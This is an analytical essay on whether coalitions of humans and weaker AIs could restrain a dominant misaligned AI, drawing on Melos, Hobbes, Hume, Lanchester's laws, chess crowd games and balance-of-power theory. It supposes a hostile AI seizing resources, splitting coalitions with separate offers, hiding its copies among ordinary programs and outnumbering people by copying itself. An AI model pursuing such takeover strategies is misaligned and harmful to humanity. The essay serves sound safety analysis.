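# Solidarity and coalitions of weaker agents as protection against a dominant AI

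## The maxim that the strong rule the weak, and the reply that the weak can unite

One concern in AI safety research is a dominant AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that is stronger than any other single agent, whether a person, company, state or another AI. Much of the research aims to give such a system goals that people could live with. Protection through coalitions is a possible way to restrain the system if that work fails. Suppose the dominant AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human interests, and gives no weight to what happens to people. It could harm them without hating them, because it has other uses for the land, electricity and factories that they use.

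A dominant AI's conscience could not protect humans, since by assumption it has none that covers them. Law alone could not protect them either, because someone has to enforce it against the strongest party, so protection must come from the power of everyone else. A coalition is any set of agents that act together against a stronger one, for any reason. Humans might form one among themselves or with weaker AIs, which are clearly less capable than the dominant AI but perhaps more capable than any human. The prospects of either coalition depend heavily on the capability gap, which is how far the dominant AI exceeds its opponents in planning, speed, technology and control of resources.

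Ancient Greek writers argued over whether the many can restrain one exceptional man. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume made the same question part of their theories of justice. They seem to disagree about how large a gap in power can get before uniting stops helping the weak.

### What happened at Melos

In 416 BC, during the war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenians sent an expedition against Melos, a small Aegean island. The Melians were descended from Spartan colonists and had stayed neutral until Athens plundered their land. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys, and the historian Thucydides sets out their exchange with the Melians in the *Melian Dialogue*. The envoys refuse to discuss who is in the right. In the translation on Fordham University's website, they tell the Melians that justice is worth arguing about only when the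 two sides are equally strong; otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

The first half of the maxim, which people usually leave out, is more useful than the second. Another translation of Thucydides makes justice depend on "the equality of power to compel". On that reading, the envoys have told the weak that they lack the power to compel the strong. The Melians could not compel Athens by themselves, so they needed someone else's strength.

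The Melians hope that Sparta will help them. They first argue that kinship and shame will oblige the Spartans to defend their own blood. The Athenian envoys reply that the Spartans, more than any people they know, consider whatever suits them honourable. The Melians then argue that Sparta will come out of self-interest, because its other friends would stop trusting it if it abandoned a colony. The envoys answer that a potential ally looks for a clear superiority of power, whatever the goodwill of those who ask, and that Sparta is unlikely to cross to an island while Athens rules the sea.

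The Melians also argue that if Athens attacks neutrals, every remaining neutral will expect to be next and become an enemy, an argument that later theorists of the balance of power would recognise. The Athenian envoys reply that mainland states worry them little, but that islanders outside the empire and resentful subjects do worry them. They have already admitted that they fear a rival empire less than subjects who rise up and overpower their rulers. They reject Melian neutrality for the same reason, since sparing one small island would look like weakness to all the others. So the envoys who state the maxim also base their policy on the chance that the weak will act against them.

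The Melians refused to submit. The Athenians walled them in, and the Melians twice captured part of the siege lines. The Fordham University text records no Spartan force coming to help them. That winter the Spartans set out to invade Argos, a different enemy, but turned back when the sacrifices at the frontier were unfavourable. Athens sent reinforcements, there was treachery inside the town, and the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and later settled five hundred colonists on the island.

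Thucydides was hardly recommending this maxim. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2025) points out that he portrays the Athenians unfavourably, and that a few months later they decided to invade Sicily, where their defeat was the start of their losing the war. Such overreach may well bring down a strong power eventually, but Athens's defeat came too late to help the Melians.

Melos is weaker evidence about coalitions than its fame suggests, though, because the only coalition fought for Athens. Allies and other islands supplied about 1,500 of the roughly 3,100 heavy infantry and eight of the thirty-eight ships. The siege shows what can happen when a weak party stands alone and relies entirely on an ally with other priorities, but not what the islands could have done together.

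### Whether many can hold down one

In *Gorgias*, Plato gives the Athenian view to a character called Callicles, who also explains why it sounds so shocking. The weak are more numerous, Callicles says, and they make the laws in their own interest, to frighten stronger people out of taking more than an equal share. They call taking more "unjust", and they tame the strongest from childhood, like young lions. Callicles thinks the strong are entitled by nature to more, and he imagines that a man with enough force will one day throw off these laws and this training and show himself master.

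Callicles's account is contemptuous, but it describes a working coalition. Its members are individually weak, and they restrain the strong with a shared rule and an upbringing. Training an AI system is similar in that people shape it while they still can and hope the shaping lasts. Callicles predicts that such shaping won't last if the one being shaped becomes strong enough.

Socrates asks Callicles whether the many are by nature stronger than the one, and Callicles agrees that they are. Socrates concludes that the laws of the many are the laws of the stronger, so by Callicles's own principle they are right by nature. Callicles complains, with some justice, that Socrates is quibbling over words, but Socrates still has a real point. If strength gives a right to rule, it is hard to see why only an individual's strength should count, and not the combined strength of a group.

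Callicles then retreats, saying that by the stronger he meant the wiser and more capable, not a pack of slaves with more muscle. He accepts Socrates' paraphrase that one wise man is often superior to ten thousand fools. For Callicles, this is a claim about who deserves to rule. If a dominant AI takes the wise man's place, it becomes a claim about who would win, because the AI is better at planning and has more technology. Socrates then asks whether the best doctor should get the most food, which is a good question about what people deserve but doesn't help settle who would win.

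A less famous Greek text addresses the problem directly. Its author is unknown, and scholars call it the Anonymus Iamblichi because it survives in the *Protrepticus* of the philosopher Iamblichus, which consists of lengthy quotations from earlier works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Wolfsdorf's translation, *The Anonymus Iamblichi* (2021), the writer imagines a man whom neither wounds nor sickness can harm, "adamantine" in body and soul, and argues that even he could not take whatever he liked. Out of respect for the law, people would unite against him, and their numbers would prevail through skill or force. He could keep his position only by using his strength to support the laws.

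The writer never explains how the crowd would defeat someone it cannot hurt. A little later he seems to take the claim back, arguing that anyone who wanted to seize law and justice from the many would need to be adamantine, and that tyrants, being flesh, succeed only where the people have already abandoned law and justice. This second argument is better because it directs attention to the state of the multitude, which the multitude can change, but it depends on the tyrant being made of flesh.

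Hobbes gives the most influential version of the reply in *Leviathan* (1651). He grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but denies that the differences are large enough to make anyone safe. In chapter 13 he writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. Even the strongest person is mortal and has to sleep. Hobbes thinks people are even closer in mind than in body, because prudence is only experience, and people who apply themselves to the same things for the same time gain equal experience.

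He sees this equality as a source of danger. People who can kill one another have reason to fear one another, and the sensible response to that fear is to strike first and keep mastering others until no remaining power could endanger you. The same reasoning creates a problem for coalitions. If a dominant AI can see that weaker agents might one day combine against it, it has a motive to act before they do. A coalition protects its members best once it exists, and the period before it forms may be the most dangerous.

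Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, adds two conditions a confederacy must meet to protect its members. First, it must be large enough that the enemy does not see odds so plainly in its favour that it is tempted to attack, so the number of members needed depends on the enemy. Second, the members must act on one judgment. If each follows his own opinion, they waste their strength opposing one another, and a very few people who agree can subdue them. A dominant AI made up of many systems acting as one would be an almost pure case of a few who agree.

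### When combining stops helping

A century after Hobbes, Hume described the opposite situation in the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines a rational species living among humans, so inferior in strength of body and mind that they are incapable of any resistance and could never, however badly provoked, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He argues that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. "Our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold their possessions, and our kindness would be the only check on what we did to them.

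Hume holds that rules of justice owe their origin and authority to their usefulness. People accept limits on what they may take because everyone gains from the arrangement, including those who would sometimes like to break it. A side that can take whatever it wants without inconvenience gains nothing by accepting limits, so the limits never arise. The essay *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as restricting true society to those who are roughly equal, whose interests help to settle the conventions. It also points out that the weaker creatures, being rational, can obey, give up their goods and resent their position, although they have no way to make their resentment matter.

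With a dominant AI, humans are in the creatures' place and the AI is in ours. On Hume's account, only kindness restrains the creatures' masters, and the AI in question has none. Kindness was a weak restraint even among people. Hume observes that Europeans, having imagined themselves as far above the American Indians as above animals, threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

Hobbes's and Hume's claims are compatible because they compare different things. Hobbes compares one person with the others around him. Hume compares one whole species with another, so his comparison already includes whatever the weak can do by uniting. Let *s* be the strength of the stronger side and *F*(*C*) the strength of a coalition *C* when its members act together. Hobbes assumes that, however strong a person is, others can form some coalition with *F*(*C*) > *s*. In Hume's example, *F*(*C*)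 < *s* even when *C* includes every creature of the weaker kind, so the weaker side still loses.

Hume's condition is stricter than certain defeat, because his creatures cannot harm the strong at all. Between his case and Hobbes's is a wide range of cases in which the weak would lose a fight to the finish but could still do damage. In writing on AI, an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to overcome all opponents even if they unite. An AI could have that advantage while its opponents kept some leverage, meaning they could make it worse off by harming it or withholding something it needs. They would be in the position of Hume's creatures only if they lost that leverage too.

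Hobbes also considers power too great to resist. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he says that men set up a sovereign by agreement because none of them could win the right to rule by force. Nothing would have stopped a man of irresistible power from ruling the others at his own discretion. Hobbes holds that dominion belongs by nature to anyone whom nobody can resist, and he puts only God in that position. He is harsher than Hume, who thinks the masters have a duty to be gentle. But they agree that confederacy protects the weak only up to a certain gap in power.

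*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) borrows an economic model of a "jungle", in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without any loss to itself. If an AI stronger than each human is added, then in the only equilibrium it takes all the resources, or leaves some if it wants only a limited amount. This result resembles the Athenian maxim that the strong rule the weak, but the model excludes the possibility that the weak unite. Its rules forbid humans to pool their strength, so the AI only has to be stronger than each human individually.

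*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper about getting groups of learning AI agents to cooperate, judged it very plausible that Hobbes's premise of equality applies to AI. *Artificial Persons* (2026) is much more doubtful. It starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted rough equality of power among the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. The paper argues that this equality depends on people being vulnerable and mortal, staying roughly the same person over time, and being unable to be in two places at once. An artificial agent may have none of these limits.

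Both papers could be right, because agents of one design, learning in one environment, may well be equal to each other but not to humans. The later paper is more relevant to a human facing a dominant AI, and it most weakens Hobbes's most reasonable-sounding claim, that equal time brings equal experience. If an AI can run as many copies and merge them afterwards, as *Artificial Persons* supposes, it could collect many lifetimes of experience while a person collects a week's worth. This doesn't prove that the gap would be as wide as the one Hume describes, but it does mean that nobody can assume Hobbes's equality for AI just because it has always held among people.

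### Alliance, solidarity and membership

Hobbes's confederates join forces because they are in the same danger. Theirs is an alliance of convenience, which each member joins because it benefits and leaves when it no longer does. Solidarity is a readiness to stand by other members of a group even when deserting them would be to one's advantage. The Melians asked the Spartans first for solidarity and then for such an alliance, but Sparta, which was not in the same danger, gave them neither.

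The difference between solidarity and an alliance for gain matters most when the strong party can make offers. A dominant AI that could not defeat all its opponents together might still win one of them over, and a member who joined for gain has no reason to refuse if the AI offers more. Solidarity would give that member a reason. The writer in Wolfsdorf's translation seems to rely on something like solidarity, since he expects people to oppose the adamantine man out of respect for law and names trust as the first result of lawfulness.

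Hobbes doubted that an alliance of the weak would last. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he says that covenants without the sword are only words, and warns that even a victorious alliance falls back into war among its members once they have no common enemy, or once some of them see as a friend a party that others see as an enemy. His solution is a common power over all of them. This is an uncomfortable solution in the case of AI, because the members would be guarding themselves against one overwhelming power by creating another.

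Who belongs to a coalition matters as much as why they joined. A coalition made up only of humans has some natural advantages. Its members have the same kind of body, and none is strong enough to be safe from the others. They are also all in the same danger if the dominant AI means to take the resources that everyone lives on. But the coalition has only human strength, and if the AI is far stronger, its members are as unable to resist as Hume's creatures.

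Adding weaker AIs to the coalition would strengthen it in planning and speed, where humans are likely to be furthest behind. But weaker AIs may not face the same danger as humans. The dominant AI might be able to satisfy a weaker AI's goals with few resources, leaving it little reason to stay in the coalition. And if the weaker AI is far more capable than people, humans become the weakest members of their own coalition and depend on its goodwill. They are then back in the predicament Hume described, though the stronger party is friendlier.

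The Greek writers and Hobbes all assume that the strong man is one and the weak are many. *Artificial Persons* doubts that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up an AI system that can copy itself at will and merge with its copies or with other systems. A dominant AI might field more copies of itself than the coalition has members, and then numbers would no longer favour the weak. The copies would also be harder to divide than a group of people. Hume remarks that men acting together have the force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women are commonly able "to break the confederacy". They can do so because the confederacy consists of separate men, some of whom can be won over. A group of AI systems that really acts as one may have no separate members to win over, in which case the weak could not divide it this way.

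### Survival and control

The Athenians offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute. The envoys called this a choice between war and security and could not understand why anyone would choose war. The Melians answered that they would not give up the freedom of a city seven hundred years old in a moment.

The two sides were talking about different goods, survival and control. Survival means that people go on living. Control means that they have a real say in what happens to them and to the world after them, including the power to reopen the terms later. Under the Athenian offer, the weaker side would have survived but lost most of its control. Hume's creatures would survive if their masters were kind, but they would have no control. A coalition could likewise be strong enough to secure one but not the other, so the claim that coalitions "protect" humanity means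 little unless the writer says which of the two is protected.

The envoys turned out to be right about survival, but they also told the Melians that Athens was offering terms because it would gain by not destroying them, since a living town could pay tribute. An AI that cares nothing for people could have the same reason to spare them, provided they have something it wants and can get more easily by leaving them alive. That is not enough reason for humans to accept whatever deal a dominant AI offers, because the bargain lasts only as long as the AI still gains from it, and once people have given up their means of resistance they cannot hold the AI to it.

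## When many weaker agents add up to more than one stronger agent

A bargain with a dominant AI protects people only to the extent that they could still resist if the AI broke it. How much they could resist depends on how the strengths of separate people, or of people and weaker AIs, combine. Often these strengths don't simply add up. A thousand people can carry more bricks than one athlete, for example, but they can't jump higher than the best jumper among them.

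### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three rules of combination in 1983. He was writing about public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide them. Protection against a common enemy is a standard example. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ are the efforts of the *n* members and *F* is what they achieve together, the rules are:

- Total effort: *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
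- Weakest link: *F* = the smallest of the *x*'s
- Best shot: *F* = the largest of the *x*'s

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, imagines a city protected by a wall. In one case, the city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, it depends on the best builder.

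All three rules could apply in a conflict with an AI. If the AI runs in many data centres, each one that people disconnect weakens it a little more, so their efforts add up. If the AI is still confined to its owner's machines and people want to keep it there, a single company that rents it servers, through carelessness or for money, defeats everyone else's precautions, so the outcome depends on the weakest effort. If the AI has released an engineered virus, only one laboratory needs to find a vaccine, so the outcome depends on the best effort, and the failures of the other laboratories do little harm.

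The rule also affects how hard members try. In Varian's model, *P*(*F*) is the probability that the defence holds. Each member *i* gains *v*ᵢ if it does, and each unit of effort costs him *c*ᵢ. A self-interested member chooses his effort *x*ᵢ to maximise *v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Under total effort, he stops when the gain from one more unit equals its cost, or *v*ᵢ*P*′(*F*) = *c*ᵢ. The member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the strongest defence and ends up providing all of it. The others do nothing, because the defence is already stronger than they would have made it themselves.

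As a result, ten million identical selfish members make the same total effort as ten. The effort that would be best for the group rises with its size, because more people benefit from each unit, but nobody has a selfish reason to supply the extra effort. Solidarity would close the gap in this model, because a member who weighed the others' benefits like his own would keep working up to the level that is best for all of them.

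When members differ, a larger group is more likely to include both someone unusually willing and someone unusually reluctant. Varian shows that adding members therefore makes the defence more reliable when it depends on total effort and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. Five careful companies might keep an AI confined more safely than five hundred, if the other 495 had no way of running it. In practice the others probably could run it if they had enough servers, so confinement would depend on them even if they never joined the group.

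One advantage of the weakest-link case is that nobody can leave the work to someone else. A shirker lowers the protection of the whole group, himself included, so each member has reason to match the others, even if they do nothing. Hirshleifer thought that disasters often resemble the weakest-link case, and that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on players who contributed one after another. The theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot, and the results strongly agreed. But the experiment was about providing a shared good, whereas a dominant AI could also pay one member to fail.

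Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyse a contest in which the defenders are only as strong as their weakest member, while the attackers are as strong as their best one. This is a fair model of many attacks on computer systems, and it favours an AI that can try many routes at once. Human attackers may each wait for a colleague to do the work, a problem that copies of an AI with one shared goal wouldn't have.

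Varian also looks at a single defender facing a single attacker, where the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is more of a burden for the defender, he has to make as much effort as he can. People facing extinction have everything to gain from a successful defence, which helps them. But effort is very little burden for an AI that can easily assign another thousand copies to the attack, and a coalition whose members each count only their own benefit acts as though it had less at stake than it does.

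Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's rules to burden-sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and found that the choice of rule can greatly change which policy makes sense. A coalition that faces a weakest-link problem should spend its money on its least reliable members, even if they are rich or undeserving. One that needs a best shot should give the money to the team most likely to succeed. A general call for everyone to do their part is the right policy when efforts add up, and even then it works only if people are willing to go beyond their own interest.

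### Lanchester's two laws

Hirshleifer's rules cover what a group produces, but in a fight the two sides also destroy each other's capacity to produce. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in that case, and a year later M. Osipov independently published similar equations in a Russian military journal. In Lanchester's equations, the value of numbers depends on the kind of fighting.

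Let the strong side have *A* units and the weak side *B* units. A unit's quality is the number of enemies it can put out of action in a given time, which is *α* for each strong unit and *β* for each weak one.

Lanchester thought of ancient battle as a series of duels. However many men a general brings, only those at the front can use their swords, and each of them faces roughly one opponent. If 50 duels are going on at a time, the strong side loses units at a rate of 50*β* and the weak side at a rate of 50*α*. Dividing one rate by the other removes the number of duels:

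d*A*/d*B* = *β*/*α*, and therefore *αA* − *βB* stays constant throughout the battle.

The side with the larger product of quality and number wins. This is the linear law: strength is quality times number.

Guns changed the arithmetic, because many people can shoot at the same target from a distance. Every unit on each side is now firing, so each side's losses depend on how many opponents are still in action:

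d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *αA* d*A* = *βB* d*B*, and integrating both sides shows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays constant. Under this square law, a force's strength is its quality times the square of its number. Number is squared because a bigger force both inflicts more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Under the square law, 100 units of quality 4 have a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000, and 200 units of quality 1 have a strength of 1 × 200² = 40,000. The two sides are equal, although each strong unit has the firepower of four weak ones.

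If the 200 instead fight as two separate groups of 100, the strong side enters the first fight with 40,000 against 10,000 and wins with 30,000 left. Since 4 × *A*² = 30,000, it still has about 87 units. The second group brings another 10,000, which leaves the strong side with 20,000, or about 71 units. The weaker side has lost everyone and the stronger side has lost about 29, though they would have been evenly matched if the 200 had fought together. This is why an opponent may try hard to split a coalition before fighting it.

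Under the linear law, the same 200 lose even when they stay together. The strong side has 4 × 100 = 400 and the weak side has 200, so the strong side wins with 50 units left. If the weak side splits up, the strong side has 75 units after the first fight and still has 50 after the second.

Military analysts sometimes use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise, reasoning that modern battles involve both kinds of fighting. With that exponent, the united 200 also lose. The table shows how many units of quality 1 would equal 100 stronger ones.

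| Quality of each stronger unit | Square law | Exponent 1.5 | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | about 252 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 2,154 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 46,400 | 1,000,000 |

Under the square law, weak agents can make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in quality with ten times the numbers, whereas under the linear law they need a hundred times the numbers. People who put their hope in "strength in numbers" often assume something like the square law, usually without saying so.

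That law holds only if all of a side's units can reach the enemy and see what they are aiming at, and if losses build up gradually, so it fails when one side can knock out the other all at once. The linear law applies to blind fire into an area where enemies are hiding, as well as to duels, because packing more people into the area also gives random shots more to hit.

An AI might therefore benefit from hiding. If its copies run unnoticed among millions of ordinary programs, its opponents must search blindly while it can see them. Their numbers then count for less than they would under the square law, while the AI keeps the advantage of aimed fire. Regular armies have had the same difficulty against guerrillas. Numbers also count for less if only a few specialists have access to the systems under attack. A billion willing helpers can't then all join the fight, and the contest is more like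 a series of duels.

The evidence for the square law is mixed even in ordinary war. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that aerial combat did not follow the square law, though it is a classic case in which numbers should have this outsized effect. They also found an asymmetry between attack and defence, which they think air-power theory has obscured by stressing massed offensives. One statistical analysis of historical battles found that the ratio of forces predicted the winner poorly. Among animals, battles between Australian meat ants and Argentine ants fitted the square law, but battles among fire ants did not.

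Lanchester's reasoning still follows from its assumptions, but nobody should treat the square law as the normal case and the linear law as an exception. A coalition with twice the numbers and a quarter of the quality is evenly matched under the square law but outmatched under the linear law, so it can't judge its chances without knowing what kind of fight it is in.

### One champion against a crowd

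The examples of guns and ants are a poor guide to planning, where people would probably be furthest behind a dominant AI. Chess offers a rough test of whether the intellect of many people adds up. Several times, a champion has played one game against thousands of people who voted on their moves.

The most famous of these games began in June 1999 on a Microsoft website. Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, played White against the "World Team", and each side had a day for each move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four young players advised the team by publishing recommended moves, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. Participants also argued on a public bulletin board, where some posted long analyses they had checked by computer. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any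 other game.

The crowd played well because it did more than average 50,000 opinions. One of the advisers, the fifteen-year-old American Irina Krush, gradually became the centre of a small group that turned analysis from the bulletin board into a recommendation, and for a long stretch the voters followed her. The crowd's weaknesses were mostly organisational. Late in the game, a delay kept her advice on one move from reaching voters in time, and they chose a different move, which many participants blamed for the defeat. One person claimed to have cast many votes in an earlier round. Since the bulletin board was public, Kasparov could also have read his opponents' plans.

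In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player and a former world champion, played a similar game against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com. Each side again had a day per move and the crowd voted, but this was freestyle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use. Carlsen had the white pieces, and Chess.com had predicted that he would win easily. After about six weeks and 32 moves, the crowd forced a draw by repeatedly checking his king. The year before, the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site, so the champion won two of these three games and drew one.

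The results fit Hirshleifer's best-shot rule better than simple addition. A crowd can play only one move at a time, so it needs one good idea and doesn't gain from 10,000 mediocre ones. If it always recognised the best suggestion, it could play better than any of its members, because different people would find the right move on different days. But recognising the best suggestion is hard because a vote favours moves that look natural, and brilliant moves often don't. The 1999 crowd dealt with this by trusting a few people who had done the work, which roughly met Hobbes's requirement that a confederacy be directed by a single judgment.

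The 2025 draw doesn't show that a crowd can hold off a superhuman opponent. The crowds included strong players who were much closer in skill to the champion than to a beginner. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human champion for years, and a crowd voting without their help would probably lose to them nearly every time. Both sides also started with the same pieces and had a day to think about each move, whereas an AI in a real conflict wouldn't have to wait for the crowd to vote.

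### When the strong side also has the numbers

In Lanchester's example and the chess games, the weaker side has the larger numbers. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that people can't count on outnumbering AI, because anyone with enough computers can copy an AI. His argument applies even if the AI is no cleverer than people. He imagines one that can do whatever a remote worker can do on a computer, and asks how many copies there would be.

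The answer depends on how much more computing it takes to create such a system than to run it. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposed that the first such AI appears around 2036. He assumed that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

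His figures date from 2022 and are very rough. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of Cotra's report. With the central estimate, there would be about 30 million copies. He was also counting on much cheaper computing, since 10³⁰ calculations at 2021 prices would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. But the argument holds even if either number is far off, because as long as training takes vastly more computing power than running, whoever can afford to make one such AI can afford to run a great many.

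About 5 billion people of working age outnumber 300 million copies by roughly 16 to 1. If all of them fought together, though they never would, they could match copies that were each about 250 times as effective in combat as a person under Lanchester's square law, or about 16 times as effective under his linear law. If the copies grew to 5 billion, people would have no numerical advantage under either law.

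Readers raised several objections in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, and one checked his arithmetic another way. A language model usually passes through most of its training text only once, so the computing power used to train it should be enough to generate roughly as much new text as it learned from. That is still an enormous amount of work, and the reader largely came to agree with Karnofsky. But he expected training text to run short, after which the number of copies would level off while each became more capable. He thought this less likely if developers returned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers have since devoted much more of their training to it.

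Other readers doubted that the copies would act together. One asked why, if AIs' goals conflict with ours, they wouldn't also conflict with each other's. Another pointed out that rival companies would own many of the AIs and would use other AIs to watch them. He also argued that whatever let AIs trust each other would help people oversee them. If they plotted by email, for instance, a person could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. A third compared the copies to slaves, whose revolts have usually failed, and thought that billions of copies would need some kind of government, which people could disrupt.

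Karnofsky replied that he had deliberately assumed hostile, coordinated AIs to ask whether they could win, and had left their motives for later. That is fair, but it limits what the arithmetic can prove. Copies of a single system avoid much of the difficulty because they start with the same goals, and one reader thought a million of them would amount to one AI. The objections are much stronger when the AIs come from different developers.

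Karnofsky also considered whether a balance of power among many companies and governments, each with its own AI, would stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation. He thought it would fail if the AIs were willing to combine against people, because the outcome would then depend on the number and resources of all AIs compared with those of all humans. By the same reasoning, people would have a better chance if some of the AIs stayed on their side. Hundreds of millions of copies of a hostile AI might then face hundreds of millions of copies of a friendly one, and the number of humans would hardly affect the result.

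## How weaker parties unite against a stronger one, and how it divides them

Numbers protect the weak only if most of them take the same side. States have been choosing sides throughout the recorded history of diplomacy, and their choices are a useful guide to a conflict with a dominant AI because no government stands above states to make them keep their promises. When one state becomes much stronger than its neighbours, each neighbour can balance (join others against it) or bandwagon (join it in the hope of safety or a share of the gains).

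### Why states might unite against the strongest

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against the strongest state even if none of them values a balance of power. They only have to want to survive and be unable to count on anyone to rescue them. Because the strongest state is the one most able to end the others' independence, they are safer on the weaker side, where their help also matters more to their allies. They can form alliances or build up their own strength, often by copying the strongest state's weapons and institutions. Waltz later claimed that hegemony, meaning one state's control over the others, had led back to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

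If Waltz is right, a dominant AI would create its own opposition by being dominant. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), agreed that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, but argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a state seems depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions look. During the Cold War, most states that could choose were more afraid of the Soviet Union than of the United States, which explains why the United States had more and stronger allies even though it was more powerful.

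Walt's amendment makes it less certain that weaker parties would balance against an AI. A very powerful AI that seemed helpful might provoke as little opposition as the United States did in Western Europe, even if its goals conflicted with ours.

Walt also made an exception for very weak states, which he thought were likely to bandwagon. A strong state has a reason to join the losing side because it can make that side win, but a very weak state can't change the result and only makes an enemy of the winner by resisting. Most individual people, and many countries, would be in that position against a dominant AI. As the capability gap grows, more of them have reason to give in, including some who would have fought if they thought it would help.

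Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that Walt had made bandwagoning look rarer than it is by treating it only as surrender to a threat. States usually balance to keep what they have, but they often bandwagon to get something they want, and they can do so even when nobody is threatening them. Napoleon, who understood that a winner attracts followers, said that conquest had made him what he was and that only conquest could keep him there.

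Some of Walt's other critics focused on politics within states. Deborah Larson argued that joining a strong power can help a weak government stay in office, because the strong power stops backing its opponents and gives it money. Steven David made a similar argument about leaders in poor countries, who may appease a hostile great power because they are more afraid of a coup. Schweller thought that Walt could answer these critics, since a leader who appeases one enemy to survive another is still balancing against the worse threat. That answer saves Walt's theory, but a president who accepts a dominant AI's help against a domestic rival has left the coalition even if his choice counts as balancing.

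Balancing also seems to depend on what the strong state wants. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared five centuries of alliances in Europe with alliances in the wider maritime system. In Europe, states often combined against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. They combined much less often against the leading sea power, and opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated. More states allied with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers are more interested in markets than in other great powers' land.

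An AI that rose by selling useful services would resemble nineteenth-century Britain more than Napoleon's France. Its customers would get richer as it got stronger, and many would have a lot to lose by opposing it.

### The test outside modern Europe

Almost all the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe until *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tested it elsewhere. The book's eight case studies cover the Assyrian empire and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The book also compares their results with a larger dataset covering most of the known history of relations between states.

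The test was generous to Waltz. The editors looked first at outcomes, asking whether power stayed divided among two or more leading states or one state came to dominate most of the others. Then they looked at behaviour, in case states had tried to balance but other factors had made them fail. They counted an alliance as balancing only if its purpose was to check the state that might dominate everyone. A king who joined that state against a local rival counted as bandwagoning, even if he thought he was balancing against the rival.

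Kaufman and colleagues found that the outcome in the eight cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". According to a reader's summary of the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing has played a part only about half of the time. This figure is rough, and playing a part isn't the same as preventing domination, but it falls far short of Waltz's claim that balancing is a law that holds in every period. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that together they gave strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international relations.

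The clearest example of a failed coalition comes from China, where seven large states competed in the fourth and third centuries BC. When Wei and then Qi became the strongest, the other states managed to check them. Then Qin, in the west, reformed its army and administration and began to grow. Its six rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it, but Qin kept breaking them up by making separate offers to their members. One of its ministers recommended befriending distant states while attacking near ones. Qin conquered the six one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out while the other five fell. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister. When Qin's army arrived, Qi surrendered with hardly a fight.

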